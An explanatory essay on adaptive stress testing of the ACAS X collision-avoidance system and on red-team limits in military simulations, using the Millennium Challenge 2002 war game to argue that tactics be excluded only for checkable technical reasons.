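Adaptive stress testing allows unusual events but gives the search a larger penalty for less likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a civil system that tells pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft. Regulators needed evidence that ACAS X was good enough to replace the existing system, TCAS.

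*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) summarises a set-up in which researchers simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, with models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots' responses. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Such failures are rare, so a tester who ran random encounters would spend nearly all the computing time on safe ones.

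Reinforcement learning takes control of chance instead:

1. The search algorithm picks a seed, the number from which the simulator computes its next random events, such as an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator moves forward one step and reports how probable that step was.
3. The algorithm receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward.
4. The cycle repeats until the aircraft nearly collide or the time runs out.

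An encounter that ends safely receives an infinite penalty. For one that ends in a near collision, the total reward is

Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ),

where P is the probability of moving from one state of the simulation to the next. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score goes to the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

Suppose one near collision requires a very late response from a pilot, with a probability of 1 in 50, and a faulty altitude reading, with a probability of 1 in 20. Its score is ln(1/50) + ln(1/20) ≈ −6.9. Another requires five separate events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and scores −11.5. Each of these five events is more likely than either of the first two, but all five have to happen together, so the second near collision happens once in 100,000 encounters and the first once in 1,000. All else being equal, the search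 favours the first.

The seeds also let the algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, return to a promising point in an encounter and try different continuations from there. This works even if a complicated simulator doesn't give access to its full internal state, because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter.

The search found several categories of near collision, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported to the ACAS X developers. They also ran a differential search for encounters where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. These comparisons gave them more confidence that ACAS X would be significantly safer than TCAS. The results became part of the case for certification, and RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted the system. As with MultiSim, the failures do not show how often the system would fail in service.

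A military tester could use the differential version to compare a new release of a system with the old one. The comparison would exclude failures that both releases share. This would remove some artifacts caused by simulator errors, but it would also hide real weaknesses common to both releases.

### Why an enemy is unlike the weather

The method depends on knowing P, which engineers can estimate in civil aviation from measured sensor errors and recordings of how aircraft usually fly. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to the future because storms do not change in response to ACAS X, and other pilots also want to avoid a collision.

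An enemy may choose a tactic precisely because it is rare. Take the airfield defence again, with the seam in the simulator's map corrected. Suppose that in past exercises drones came from one direction in 98% of raids and from opposite sides in 2%. Red wins 20% of raids from one direction and 60% from two. The testers reward red according to

w + λ ln p,

where w is a tactic's win rate, p its frequency in past exercises and λ the weight of the penalty. Attacking from two sides raises w by 0.40, but it costs an extra λ × ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9λ. If λ is above roughly 0.10, red attacks from one direction and the testers report a win rate of 20%. An enemy who had watched the same exercises would attack from two sides and win 60% of the time. The tactic's rarity might even help, if the gun crews had hardly practised against it.

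The penalty would not reliably keep out artifacts either. Before the correction, red could win by flying straight along the seam, and a straight approach is ordinary. The log-probability measures how unusual an event is under the model, not whether the simulator represents it correctly.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by applying the penalty only to chance. The score would then include the log-probabilities of wind, sensor noise and engine failures, but not those of red's decisions. An attack that depends on ten unlikely chance events would still score badly, without the same penalty falling on one that needs only an unconventional commander.

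### Millennium Challenge 2002

Human red commanders can face the same limits. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, which combined simulated forces with real troops and cost $250 million. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had conducted, intended to assess the Rapid Decisive Operations concept. The red commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general.

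In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructs the events from interviews with senior participants and the official report. Blue issued an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and was over in five or ten minutes, according to Van Riper.

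General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had the simulated ships refloated because real troops were waiting to practise a landing. The controllers then forbade red to fire on blue's transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences in the open, where blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise.

Critics regard this as a suppressed warning. Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Office of the Secretary of Defense partly declassified in 2024. Red could not start an attack for twelve hours each night, but from 29 July the rules let blue attack during those hours. From the same day, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to red's forces. When blue could not gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers told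 red to script a surrender on two of them. The National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024) quotes the journalist who obtained the document as saying that the findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The organisers blamed much of the disaster on the simulation. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon briefing, Kernan described two faults. Peacetime rules kept the real ships in lanes close to the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the fleet was within sight of the shore when it would normally have been over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they had begun attacking civilian aircraft and shipping. Both faults helped red, so some of the 19 sinkings may have been artifact wins.

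Blue also benefited from simulation artifacts. By Van Riper's count, its ships fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, 67 more than the Navy could have had even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

### What the record settles

Kernan confirmed at the briefing that red had sunk the fleet. The exercise controllers had put the official loss at only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper's report says they based that number on what blue needed to continue.

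The record also supports Van Riper's account of the ending. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, but the command's own final report, quoted by Zenko, says the controllers restricted red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Blue's victory is therefore no evidence that its new concepts worked.

After the attack, the staff discovered another modelling fault, which had prevented some of blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the losses. Only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. The reassessment resembles a rerun with one error corrected, but it comes from the red commander's report and could not show how either side would have reacted. It also left the fleet close to the shore. Neither the briefing nor Van Riper's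 report describes a rerun with the ships over the horizon and their defences working, so it is unknown how many of the 19 a real attack would have sunk.

Blue's failure to see the attack coming was a real weakness that better models of the missiles or ships would not have removed. An assessment dated 15 July noted that red's flights over water looked like practice for a coordinated strike on a major ship. On 26 July red rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft, and blue did not react. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, conceded at the briefing that the intelligence tool meant to warn the staff had failed, although he said the blue commander had sensed what was coming.

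The evidence is consistent with a surprising but possible tactic, though the simulator may have exaggerated its success. Kernan treated at least part of it as illegitimate. According to Zenko, when Van Riper complained to Kernan, he replied, "The OPFOR would never have done what you did" (OPFOR means opposing force). Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the blue commander who lost the fleet, thought Van Riper had done exactly what a red commander should do.

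### A reason that somebody can check

Testers can guard against both errors with one rule: exclude a tactic only for a stated physical or technical reason that somebody can check, and never because it is unfamiliar. The arguments over Millennium Challenge and the airfield show how the rule works:

| Proposed limit on red | Reason given | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Drones may not fly more than 40 kilometres | Their batteries run out | Exclude longer flights once engineers have measured the batteries |
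| The missile attack on the fleet does not count | The ships were too close to shore, with their defences off | Correct both faults and let red try again |
| No nerve gas | It does not fit the enemy commander's "persona" | Keep the tactic |
| No chemical attack on the landing zone | The transport aircraft are available for only 36 hours | Omit the attack from the exercise and record the threat as untested |
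| No drone attack from two sides | Doctrine does not describe one | Keep the tactic |

Van Riper heard the "persona" argument when he first proposed using nerve gas. When red asked again, the controllers refused because blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. Kernan cited the 36-hour limit and added that in a real war blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear. That is a fair reason to restrict an exercise with live troops, but it gives no information about how blue would cope with a chemical attack.

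An intelligence officer might object that an enemy lacks the skill for some tactics, even if it has the equipment. An air force that has never coordinated a large strike may well bungle its first. The officer can give this objection a technical basis by estimating how late the aircraft would arrive or how often their crews would lose contact. Engineers can then add those delays and failures to the simulator so that red can try the strike under realistic handicaps.

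If testers doubt a limit, they can train red both with and without it. In the airfield example, an assumption about the enemy's habits changes the win rate by 40 percentage points. If testers don't have time to test every tactic, they can start with the most likely ones and list the rest as untested. If an enemy could use nerve gas but probably would not, they can report the gas's effect alongside an estimate of how likely its use is. Analysts can then revise that estimate later without rerunning the battle.
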